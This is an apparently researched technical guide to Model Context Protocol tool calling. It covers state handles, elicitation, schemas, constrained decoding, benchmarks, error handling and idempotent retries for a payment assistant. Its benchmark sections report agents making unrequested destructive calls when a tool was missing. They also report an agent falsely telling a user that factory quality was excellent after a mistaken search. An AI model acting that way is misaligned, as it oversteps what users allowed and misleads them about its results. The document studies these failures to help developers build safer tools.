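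A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns an explicit identifier, or handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For instance, the bank could offer `create_draft`, which returns the draft payment's identifier `drf_91c0`, and `submit_draft`, which takes that identifier. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and pass them between tools, but it gives no measurements. The change also relies on the model to pass the right handle. If two drafts are open and the model submits the wrong one, the server still receives a valid handle.

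The specification advises that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the bank should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use draft `drf_91c0`. A server without logins can't do this, so anyone who learns a handle can use it. Such a server should make its handles long and random and let them expire. The model reads handles as text, so it could reveal one by repeating it in an email.

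The method and tool name now appear in the headers of each web request as well as in its body. A company's gateway (a program that all outgoing requests pass through) can therefore limit or block calls to `send_payment` without reading the body. But a request could name `search` in its header and `send_payment` in its body, so Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes the body to reject requests where the two don't match. Older versions of the protocol lack this rule, so gateways that rely on these headers should reject requests that use an older version.

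A server can also mark particular arguments for clients to copy into headers. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not for the type `number`, which the bank's schema uses for `amount`. A gateway that reads only headers couldn't enforce the £1,000 limit unless the bank changed the field to a whole number of pence. Passwords and personal data shouldn't go in these headers, because every machine along the route may be able to read them.

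**Cached lists.** The bank's reply sets `ttlMs` to 300,000, so the client can reuse the tool list for five minutes. This saves requests, and if the server also keeps its tools in the same order, the model provider can more often reuse its earlier processing of the definitions. But the bank might withdraw `send_payment` during those five minutes while the host still offers it to the model. A client can subscribe to notices of such changes, but the bank must still refuse calls to the withdrawn tool, because Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) treats the five minutes as a hint, not a promise that the list will stay the same.

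Caches must not share a list labelled `private` between users with different permissions. If the bank wrongly labelled a customer's list `public`, other customers might receive it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit defaults to the cautious settings, `private` and a cache lifetime of zero milliseconds.

The maintainers also deprecated roots and sampling, two features that let servers send requests to the host. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt them. Roots let a server request a list of folders to work in. Developers can now pass folders as tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings.

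Sampling let a server use the host's model, so a mail server could have a long thread summarised without its own account at an AI company. The suggested replacement is for the server to call an AI company directly. The previous revision's overview, Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, called for users to approve each sampling request and to control the prompt and how much of the answer the server could see. A host has no such control over calls a server makes through its own account, and the user may not know which company receives the email thread.

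### Asking the user in the middle of a call

Elicitation remains. The bank might need it to confirm a payment before sending the money. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes the older arrangement, in which the server sent its own request to the client while the original call stayed open. Since July 2026, servers have to use multi round-trip requests instead, in which the first call ends and the client repeats it with the answer attached. For the Northgate payment, the steps are:

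1. The client sends `tools/call` with `id` 2, as before.
2. The server replies that it needs more input, and the first request ends.
3. The host shows the bank's question to the user and collects the answer.
4. The client sends the same call again with a new `id`, the answer and the server's saved state.
5. The server checks the state and the answer, then makes the payment or asks again.

In step 2, the server's result looks like this:

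```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Pay £480.00 to Northgate Printing?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["approve"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
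  "requestState": "(protected text that only the bank can interpret)"
}
```

In step 4, the client adds two fields beside the original name and arguments:

```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "approve": true } }
  },
  "requestState": "(the same text, unchanged)"
}
```

The bank's server doesn't have to store the call between steps 2 and 4, because the retry contains everything needed to finish it, so another copy of the server can take over. In the release announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, said that its MCP server couldn't easily support elicitation before because it runs without stored sessions. Supabase plans to use the new pattern to confirm steps such as a query that would delete data.

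`requestState` passes through the client, which could change it. The maintainers' post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026), illustrates the pattern with a server that sends the prompt "Delete 3 files?" The sample state is encoded in Base64, a standard way to write data as plain characters that anyone can decode. It contains a list of files named a, b and c. A client could replace those names after the user had answered. If the server then deleted every file in the returned list, it would delete files that the user was never asked about.

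Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat returned state as if an attacker controlled it. Whenever the state affects permissions, access to data or what the server does, the server has to protect it against tampering and reject any state that fails the check. An HMAC is one way to do this. It's a short code computed from a message and a secret key. The bank could build its state as

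requestState = (s, HMAC(K, s)), where s = (user, expiry time, H(method, arguments)).

K is a key that only the bank's servers hold, and H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of its input. When the state comes back, the server recomputes the HMAC from s. If anyone has altered s without knowing K, the two codes won't match. The server can also encrypt the state if the client shouldn't be able to read it.

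Each of the three parts of s prevents a different kind of reuse. The user's identity prevents one customer from presenting state that the bank issued to another. The expiry time prevents old state from being used. The fingerprint ties the state to its original request, so a client can't obtain state for a £480 payment to Northgate and attach it to a £5,000 payment to someone else. The specification recommends all three but doesn't require them.

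Even together, these checks don't stop a client from sending the same approved payment twice before the state expires, since both requests would pass. A server that must act only once has to record the state it has already accepted. If the bank runs several copies of its server, they have to share that record, which brings back some of the storage the revision was meant to make unnecessary.

The HMAC also doesn't show that the user consented. The bank wrote the state, but the client wrote `"approve": true`, and a faulty or dishonest host could write that without asking the user. A bank that needs proof of consent has to ask the customer through its own channel, such as its mobile app.

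Servers can now ask for input only while they are processing a client's request. The maintainers conclude that a user is "never prompted out of nowhere", since each question results from something the user or the agent started. But the agent may have started a payment because of a forged invoice, so a question asking the user to confirm the payment isn't evidence that it is genuine.

### What the specification requires

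In the specification, MUST in capitals marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for a good reason. The main rules for safety and reliability are:

| Party and subject | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| Server: tool calls | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Return tools in a stable order |
| Server: structured results | Match the output schema, if the tool has one | Repeat the data as text |
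| Server: headers | Reject headers that disagree with the body | – |
| Server: returned state | Distrust it, protect it where tampering matters, and enforce single use where needed | Tie it to a user, a request and an expiry time |
| Server: resources | Validate addresses and sanitise file paths | Restrict sensitive resources and check permissions |
| Client: each request | Give the protocol version and capabilities | Identify itself |
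| Client: returned state | Send it back unchanged | – |
| Client: tool annotations | Distrust a server's claims about its tools unless it trusts the server | – |
| Client: human approval | – | Let a person refuse calls, confirm sensitive ones and see the inputs first |
| Client: tool results | – | Validate them before the model reads them |
| Client: operation | – | Set time limits and log tool use |

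Human approval and the checking of tool results are therefore only recommendations. A host can let its model send payments without asking anyone, give the model the bank's response unchecked, and still comply with the specification.

The overview of the previous revision uses stricter-sounding language, stating that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The Model Context Protocol project keeps this sentence in a draft overview for the 2026 revision. The lower-case "must" doesn't make consent a formal requirement, because both overviews define key words such as "MUST" as having their formal meaning only in capitals. Both also state that MCP can't enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

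There are practical reasons to recommend approval rather than require it. A user who had to approve every email search would soon stop reading the requests, and some agents run overnight with nobody available to approve calls. A requirement would also be hard to enforce, because a server cannot tell from a message whether a person approved it.

The specification can't force an implementation to follow a MUST, but the other side can sometimes detect a violation. The bank's server can reject a request that lacks a protocol version, and a client can check a structured result against its schema. But a client can't check whether a server limits the rate of calls or controls access properly. The specification also requires servers to "sanitise" outputs without defining the term. An account number in an email might come from a real invoice or a forged one, and the mail server usually can't distinguish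 them. A malicious server can break every rule in the table and still send well-formed messages, so the host has to decide which servers to connect to before it relies on them to follow the rules.

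## What does a schema guarantee about a tool call?

Before the bank's server sends any money, MCP requires it to validate the inputs, and the tool's schema lists most of what it should check. Tool schemas use JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the form of JSON data. In the bank's definition of `send_payment`, `type` makes `amount` a number, `required` names the five fields every call must have, and `enum` limits `currency` to three codes. An amount of −480 would still pass, because it is a number. The bank could tighten two of the fields like this:

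```json
{
  "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 1000 },
  "account": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^GB[0-9]{2}[A-Z]{4}[0-9]{14}$" }
}
```

The `pattern` accepts only text formatted as a British account number. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) began allowing any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema in a tool's schema. The proposal for this change lists keywords for alternatives, conditions and references to shared definitions. The bank could use a condition to require the British format only for payments in pounds.

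All these rules check only the contents of the call. They can't compare the account number with Northgate's invoice or with what the user wanted, so a thief's account number can pass if it fits the pattern.

### Constrained decoding

Software can check a finished call against the schema and reject it if it doesn't fit. It can also apply the schema while the model is writing, so that an invalid call never appears. This second method is called constrained decoding. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software picks one. Constrained decoding changes that process as follows:

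1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid call.
2. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. It masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token from the new distribution and repeats the process until the call is complete.

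If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and V is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in V,

for each allowed token, and zero for the rest.

Suppose the user receives an invoice in euros, and the bank's tool for foreign payments allows only EUR and USD. Treating each currency name as a single token, the model might give these probabilities:

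| Token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| EUR | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714 |
| euros | 0.3 | 0 |
| USD | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286 |

The output is now always valid. The chance of the right currency rises from 50% to 71%, but the chance of a payment in dollars also rises, from 20% to 29%. Without the mask, the model would write "euros" 30% of the time, and the server would reject those calls before any money moved. Retrying those calls until they were valid would produce the same 71–29 split, unless the error message changed the model's probabilities.

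The mask can do more damage when the schema doesn't allow the right value. Suppose the bank limits `payee` to a list that contains Northern Gas and Westfield Water but not Northgate Printing. The model starts to write "Northgate", and the mask allows "North" because "Northern Gas" starts with it. The mask then blocks "gate" and allows only "ern", so the call names Northern Gas. Without the mask, a check on the finished call would have rejected "Northgate Printing", and the assistant could have told the user that the payee wasn't on the list. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a value such as "not listed".

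Constrained decoding guarantees that a tool call matches its schema only if the model finishes the call and the decoder supports every keyword in the schema. If the model reaches its length limit partway through, the JSON will be incomplete. The server therefore still needs to validate each call.

### Do format rules make answers worse?

The best-known evidence that strict formats can do harm comes from Tam and colleagues (2024). *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that they found a 10–30% drop in reasoning performance. A JSON format can force a model to fill in the answer field before it has finished reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) also reports that when a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters has to express its intermediate steps through field names and quotation marks, formatting can take up a significant part of its capacity, and the model may give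 a wrong answer that still fits the schema.

*The Format Tax* (2026) separates the effect on accuracy of asking for a structured answer from that of masking tokens. Most of the open-weight models it tested lost accuracy on most tasks when the prompt asked for structure, with or without a mask, which suggests that the mask isn't the main cause. Recent closed models seem to have largely avoided this loss.

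In reply, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that a fair test of the mask should keep the prompt and the required format the same. Constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding in such tests, and the formula above helps explain why. The sum in the denominator is never more than 1, so the mask can't make any valid output less likely. It therefore can't lower the expected score on a test that marks every invalid output as wrong. But such a test counts a rejected payment and a payment in the wrong currency as equal failures, even though only the payment in the wrong currency costs the user money.

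The two sides partly agree. *Constrained Decoding* also found that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning in ordinary text, and *The Format Tax* recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason freely before they wrote the structured answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) used this order to get 100% valid output with 5–20 extra tokens. When the constraint started too early and cut the reasoning short, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by more than 30%. An agent that reasons before each tool call already uses the better order, so developers have little reason to put its reasoning inside the call.

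### Four properties of a correct call

A correct call needs valid syntax, a tool that exists, the right tool for the request, and the right values in its arguments. Software can enforce the first two, but only part of the others:

| Property | Example of a failure | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | The call has no amount | Guarantee it, by constraining the output or rejecting invalid calls |
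| Existing tool | The model calls `pay_invoice`, which no server offers | Guarantee it, by allowing only listed names |
| Right tool | The model puts the bill in the calendar when the user asked to pay it | Withhold some tools, but not tell which of the others the user needs |
| Right values | The £480 goes to a thief's account | Limit the values, and compare them with a trusted record if there is one |

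*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports 464 calls to nonexistent tools in the logs of 4,388 conversations with six models. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server treats an unknown tool name as a protocol error, so the call fails without running anything.

Whether an argument value can be checked depends largely on whether the correct value is recorded somewhere the model can't change. An account number can be checked against the user's approved list. But if Northgate has sent two invoices and the user meant only one, no record shows which, so the assistant has to ask.

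A schema also applies to one call at a time, so it can't detect a call that the model should have made but didn't. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when a request needed about 70 at once. An assistant asked to pay 80 invoices could make only valid calls and still leave some suppliers unpaid.

### Wrong tools and invented arguments

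*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese, covering 63 tools. In 2,500 requests, the model had to call one or more tools. The other 500 were traps, where the model had to avoid a tempting tool or call no tool at all. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of the 2,500 requests, and the last is a percentage of the traps.

| Model | Fully correct | Missed a needed tool | Wrong arguments | Made an unwanted call |
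|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 33.2 |

Errors in dates and times were the most common argument errors for every model, occurring in 8–10% of requests. A schema can require a correctly formatted date, but it can't determine which dates a user means by "this week".

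These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because Xu and colleagues made traps harder if a reference model avoided them too easily. With an easier mix of requests, GPT-5.4's rate of unwanted calls fell from 33.2% to 4.2%, which moved it from worst to best of the five models. The ranking therefore also depends on which requests a test includes.

Wrong arguments can be hard to notice when a tool returns an empty result instead of an error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent for factory data that was asked about faults at a bonding station. The database called the station S4, but the agent searched for "BOND-1" and found no records. It then reported that quality was excellent, although the station had the most fault reports on the line that week.

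Chethan then put 72 ordinary questions to one model, Qwen3-32B, in simulations of six industries. The model invented identifiers in 31 calls (43%) when the tools accepted any text as an identifier, and in none when the schema listed the permitted identifiers. The paper accounts for some of the other free-text calls inconsistently, so the 43% is a rough figure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the listed identifiers came with extra information about the factory, and the list showed the model which names existed. Chethan expects a plain list would prevent most of the invented identifiers. That seems likely, and a list is easy to add wherever the valid values are few and known in advance.

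### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The standard test of tool calling is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), built from functions and requests supplied by experts and users. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the three parts of version 4 that run offline, which contain 4,441 prompts in total. The benchmark's developers wrote the prompts in the first part, and the public supplied those in the second. In both parts, the prompts vary in how many functions they offer and how many calls they require. Some offer only functions that don't fit the request, so the correct response is to call none. The third part consists of longer conversations.

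For a single request, BFCL parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from each argument and its value, and compares the tree with a reference answer. This tests the choice of tool and the argument values as well as the syntax, without running the function.

The longer conversations use eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging service and a trading account. Each of the 200 conversations has four versions: a basic one, one with a missing function, one with missing information and one with a very long context. After each user turn, the software compares the state of the services with the state that the reference calls would have produced. It also checks that the results of the reference calls appear among the model's results.

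Kovalenko and Redchych point out that this method ignores extra calls as long as the final state is right. The user's lines are also fixed in advance, so a model that asks for permission before it pays gets no answer and fails the turn. In the basic version, the reference answers to 322 of 734 turns include calls that delete data, send messages, spend money or do something similar, with no request for permission first.

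They therefore rescored the conversations. Under their stricter rule, a model also fails if it repeats a change that should happen once, or takes a destructive action that the reference answer doesn't include. They count an action as destructive if it deletes or overwrites data, affects other people, moves money or acts on the physical world. Averaged over the four versions, the scores in per cent were:

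| Model | BFCL score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 36.1 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official measure but lower on the stricter one. Many of the destructive calls came when the function a model needed was missing. In the 200 conversations where this happened, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 destructive calls that nobody had asked for. Calls like these could all satisfy their schemas. For example, an invoice assistant that behaved this way might respond to a missing payment tool by emailing Northgate a promise to pay.

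Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 single-request tasks from BFCL, each requiring at least one call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 86.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 84.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2%, below the much older GPT-4o at 81.9%. But when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its calls as Python instead of JSON, it scored 82.8% on the same tasks, so its low JSON score can't be due only to a poor understanding of the requests.

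These scores have margins of error of about four or five points, and the reference answers add more uncertainty. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), experts reviewed 200 BFCL tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. A lead of a few points on BFCL is therefore weak evidence that one model calls tools better than another.

### Why descriptions steer the choice of tool

Suppose the bank also offers `request_payment`, which asks someone else to send the user money. Its schema could be identical to that of `send_payment`, with the same five fields and types. The model would then have to rely on the tools' names and descriptions to choose between them. Schlapbach argues that a tool's author should prioritize a complete account of the tool's meaning over precise syntax, because a model learns from the description why and when to use the tool.

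MCP accepts any text as a description, and many descriptions are poor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025 and used a language model to compare their descriptions with their code. They found 7,894 cases where a tool shared its name with another tool. Descriptions gave a parameter the wrong meaning in 3,449 cases, left out what the tool returns in 3,093, and didn't explain when to use the tool in 2,972.

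To measure the effect of such flaws, they ran two experiments with GPT-4o mini. They gave the tools random identifiers in both, so that names couldn't influence the choice. In the first, they took ten types of server and wrote good and poor versions of each description, changing one quality at a time while the code stayed the same. They then made 1,000 requests, from a bare "Read file" to a full explanation with the file's location. The table shows how often the model chose the tool, in per cent:

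| Quality of the description | Good version | Poor version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8 | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| Matches the code | 15.9 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| Covers parameters, results and side effects | 14.3 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Leaves out unnecessary detail | 10.6 | 9.1 | 1.5 |

A clear statement of purpose mattered most when the request was vague (a 14.2-point difference). For the most detailed requests, accuracy had the largest effect (10.0 points), and the effect of completeness rose to 8.3 points.

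In the second experiment, which was closer to a real choice between competitors, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five existing servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. However, they don't report how often the model chose those servers before the rewrite, so some of the gap may have existed already. The experiment also used only one small, older model, so we can't tell from it how strongly current models respond to descriptions.

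All five servers in each group could do the job, so the better description attracted calls without improving the tool. A better description can help a model find the right tool, but a malicious developer can also use one to divert calls from the bank's tool.

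## What happens when a tool call fails or runs twice?

A good description can lead the model to the right payment tool, but the call can still fail. The bank might reject an argument, its server might crash, or the connection might drop before the reply arrives. The right next step depends on whether the money has left the account, which the assistant can't always find out.

### Two kinds of error

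MCP servers can report a failure in two ways. A protocol error replaces the result with a numeric code and a short message. Servers use it for unknown tool names, malformed requests and their own faults. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with `isError` set to `true` and a text explanation. It covers failures inside the tool, such as an amount above the bank's limit. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show tool execution errors to the model but makes showing protocol errors optional, so a model may never learn why a call ended in a protocol error.

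The specification used to be unclear about which type of error bad arguments should cause. It listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors. The proposal *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), also known as SEP-1303, illustrates the harm with a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. The tool's schema can require the format dd/mm/yyyy, but it can't require a date later than today. Suppose a model requests a flight for 12/12/2024 in August 2025. If the server replies with the protocol error "Invalid params", the model doesn't see the reason and may send another past date. The coding tool Cursor typically repeated the same call three times in such cases.

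If the server returns a tool execution error instead, the model can read "Dates must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025" and request 12/12/2025. The maintainers adopted this change in the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol. The proposal contains no measurements to support its prediction that more tasks will succeed. The prediction is plausible for this example because the model lacked only the current date, which the message supplies.

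A helpful error message can also lead a model to split a large bill into payments below the bank's limit. The bank could prevent this by capping the daily total in its own code.

A tool call can return an error even after it has taken effect. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript kit, the kit turns nearly every exception in a tool's code into a tool execution error and gives the model the exception's message. Suppose the bank's function sends the £480 and then crashes while saving the receipt. The model would read "Cannot save receipt" in a result marked as an error, and might pay Northgate again.

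### When no reply arrives

A client should set a time limit on each request so that it doesn't wait forever. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the client should cancel the request when the limit passes and ignore any reply that arrives later. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't stop. A payment may therefore go through even though the client cancelled it, and the client should ignore the confirmation if it arrives late.

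From the client's side, these three cases look the same:

1. The request never reached the bank.
2. The bank's server crashed partway through.
3. The bank made the payment, but its reply got lost.

When a tool call returns no response, even a more capable model can't tell whether the call ran, because that information isn't in its context. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, compares this to the Two Generals Problem, in which two armies have to agree on a time to attack but can communicate only by messengers who may be captured. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one can't know whether it arrived. Telling a model to be careful about retries doesn't solve this.

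The Model Context Protocol doesn't currently assign a standard error code to client-side timeouts. It advises developers to make sure these local errors can't be mistaken for replies from the server. For the invoice assistant, "No reply, payment status unknown" would be much safer than "Payment failed".

A client that never resends a request provides at-most-once execution, so the bank makes each payment once or not at all. A client that resends until it gets a reply provides at-least-once execution, as long as a reply eventually arrives, so the bank makes each payment but may make it more than once.

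Suppose the bank completes 1,000 payments and 2% of its replies get lost. An assistant that retries blindly will pay about 20 bills twice. At £480 each, that is £9,600 in duplicate payments. If replies to the retries also disappear 2% of the time and the assistant keeps trying, the expected number of extra payments is

1,000 × (0.02 + 0.02² + 0.02³ + …) = 1,000 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 20.4.

Suppose another ten requests never reach the bank. The assistant now has about 30 payments with no reply. If it retries them all, it pays the ten unpaid bills but duplicates the other 20 payments, and if it retries none, ten suppliers go unpaid.

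Several layers of software may also retry the same call independently. If the model, the host and a network library each make up to three attempts, a single payment can produce 27 requests. In the conference talk *Why MCP actions aren’t as safe as you think*, Munjal recommends making one layer responsible for retries and having the others pass failures up.

The safe response depends on what the failure reveals about the payment:

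| Response | Has the bank paid? | Safe next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown tool | No | Use a listed tool |
| Invalid argument, rejected before payment | No | Correct it, if the right value is known |
| Too many requests, rejected before payment | No | Wait, then retry |
| Crash inside the tool or server | Unknown | Check the account, or retry in a way the bank can recognise |
| Time limit or broken connection | Unknown | The same |

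Checking the account before retrying prevents most duplicate payments. But the first request might still be in progress, so the bank could show no payment during the check and complete it a second later.

### Making a retry harmless

An operation is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Setting an order's quantity to 7 is idempotent, while adding 1 to the quantity is not. A payment isn't naturally idempotent, but the caller can make it so with an idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended payment. For the Northgate invoice, the process would be:

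1. Before its first attempt, the host generates the key `k_58d2` and saves it.
2. The bank receives the call, records the key and makes the payment.
3. The reply gets lost.
4. The host sends the same details and the same key again.
5. The bank finds the key in its records and returns the original result without paying again.

The bank's code might look like this:

```python
def send_payment(details, key):
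    with database.transaction():
        earlier = payments.find(key)
        if earlier is None:
            return payments.create(key, details)
        if earlier.details != details:
            raise ValueError("Key already used for another payment")
        return earlier.result
```

The transaction ensures that the database saves both the key and the payment, or neither. If the bank saved the payment first and crashed before saving the key, a retry would make the payment again. The database also has to reject duplicate keys, since two requests arriving together could both find no earlier payment.

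Here `create` only records an instruction to pay, and a separate program sends the money. That program could crash after sending the money but before recording the payment, so the payment network must also recognise duplicates. If it does, the bank can guarantee a single payment as long as the host reuses the key and the bank keeps the key for longer than any retry could take.

The host should generate the key, because a model might invent a new one each time it writes the call. Munjal points out that models also rephrase arguments when they retry, so the first call might give the reference as "2291" and the second as "Invoice 2291". If the host treats the second call as a new payment and gives it a new key, the bank will pay twice. The host could instead tie the key to the user's original request and reuse it for every attempt to pay that invoice. If the details differ between attempts,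 the host can ask the user what to do.

MCP has no standard field for such a key. The bank can add one to its tool's inputs, but a host built to work with any server won't be programmed to fill it in, so the model may do it instead. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warned that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it. A server can label a tool idempotent in an annotation, but the annotation doesn't guarantee that the tool is.

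### Retrying under the July 2026 rules

Model Context Protocol servers can send a reply over a stream, a connection that stays open while they work. Under earlier revisions of the protocol, a client whose stream broke could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The July 2026 revision removed this option, and clients must now reissue the lost request with a new request identifier, according to the protocol's list of changes.

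Read literally, this requires the assistant to send the payment again. The maintainers probably meant only that a client that still wants an answer can't resume the old request, but the transport rules don't include that qualification. Model Context Protocol requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and recommends that it stop work as soon as practical, but includes no warning there about payments that have already gone through. The separate cancellation rules cover the case where the work finishes first, but they require both sides to handle this "gracefully" without explaining how.

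*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) explains that resumable streams are removed so that servers do not have to store information about each request after its connection fails. However, a bank still needs its own records to prevent duplicates, as it does for single-use approvals, so each tool's developer now has to provide this record-keeping.

The bank can't use the request identifier to spot a retry, because the retry has a different one. Even before the change, the identifier was a poor substitute for an idempotency key, because a client can reuse one after receiving a reply, and two clients can use the same one at the same time. Comparing the requests' contents isn't reliable either, since a user might mean to send £480 to Northgate twice.

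The bank could allow only one payment per supplier and invoice number. This would stop most duplicates, but it would also block customers from paying an invoice in instalments and miss a duplicate if the model wrote the invoice number differently the second time.

The draft payments described earlier offer another solution, because creating a draft moves no money. If the reply to `create_draft` is lost, a retry leaves only an unused draft. If the reply to `submit_draft` is lost, the assistant can submit the same draft again, and the bank can see that it has already paid. The draft's handle works like an idempotency key without any change to MCP. But if the model creates and submits a new draft after the reply to `submit_draft` is lost, the bank will still pay twice.

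Hefner and Roth direct developers to tasks for work that has to survive a broken connection. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) defines a task as a lasting record of a job that the client can check on later. The server must save the task before it returns a task identifier in place of a final result. If the host then loses its connection or restarts, it can use the identifier to get the result. The status "completed" includes tool calls that returned an error, so a host that marked an invoice as paid whenever its task was completed would sometimes be wrong.

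The server creates the identifier, so the client learns it only from the first reply. If that reply is lost, the client can't retry without risking a duplicate, as the vendor newsletter TinyFish pointed out about an earlier version of tasks. The current extension has the same gap, but the dangerous period is much shorter because the connection has to survive only until the task exists, not until the job ends. Support has also been slow to arrive. Davis (2026) asked in the subtitle of the talk *MCP Tasks (async)* why no agents were supporting the feature.

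### Testing agents with deliberate faults

Developers can test how agents handle failures by causing some on purpose, a method called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran as a ReAct agent and as a Reflexion agent, which also reflects in writing on its failures before trying again.

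In the experiments, Gupta set 17.5% of tool calls to fail through a mix of time-outs, refusals because of too many requests, incomplete replies, replies in an unexpected format and out-of-date data. Agents using Gemini succeeded in both of two runs on 96.9% of tasks under normal conditions and on 84.0% when Gupta both injected faults and reworded the requests. Gupta reports a decline of 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion from faults alone.

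Separate runs tested some of the faults individually, with 80 attempts for each:

| Fault | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time-outs | 79 | 98.75% |
| Incomplete replies | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixed faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Too many requests | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the worst and best results differ by only four attempts, which could be chance. The size of the overall loss is also unclear, because the mixed-fault score is close to the 96.9% that agents reached without faults. Gupta observed agents giving up when they hit a rate limit, a fault the runtime could easily handle by waiting and retrying.

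ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler design retries more effectively. That may be right, but the sample is small enough that the gap could be due to chance.

The test has a more serious limitation for payments. In the published algorithm, a simulated time-out returns an error without running the tool, so retrying is always correct. An agent that resends every timed-out payment without checking whether the first attempt went through would do well on this test, but it would pay some bills twice in real use.

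A better test would run the tool, discard its reply and count how many payments the bank made. Checking only the final state can miss a duplicate call. In Gupta's sample scheduling task, for example, the calendar stores each meeting under its date and time, so a duplicate booking would overwrite the first.

### Undoing an action

When a duplicate or mistaken action does get through, the agent may be able to reverse it. An undo restores the earlier state, as when the assistant deletes a calendar entry it has just made. A compensating action leaves the first action in place and tries to offset it, for example by asking Northgate to refund a second payment. The tools in the invoice example differ in how much they allow:

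| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft payment | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Create a calendar entry | Delete the entry | Notifications already sent |
| Send a payment that the bank holds for review | Ask the bank to cancel it | A late or missed payment |
| Send a payment that has gone through | Ask for a refund | The loss, if the payee refuses |
| Send an email | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient has read or passed on |

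No software can make someone forget an email or force a thief to return money. Even an action that looks reversible can have permanent side effects. In Munjal's example, a support ticket ends up in the same state after every retry, but each retry emails everyone following it.

Compensation can also fail. If the assistant's refund request gets no reply, the refund may or may not have gone through, and resending the request could issue a second one, so compensating actions need idempotency keys too. The runtime should usually undo the steps of a multi-step task in reverse order, since later steps may depend on earlier ones.

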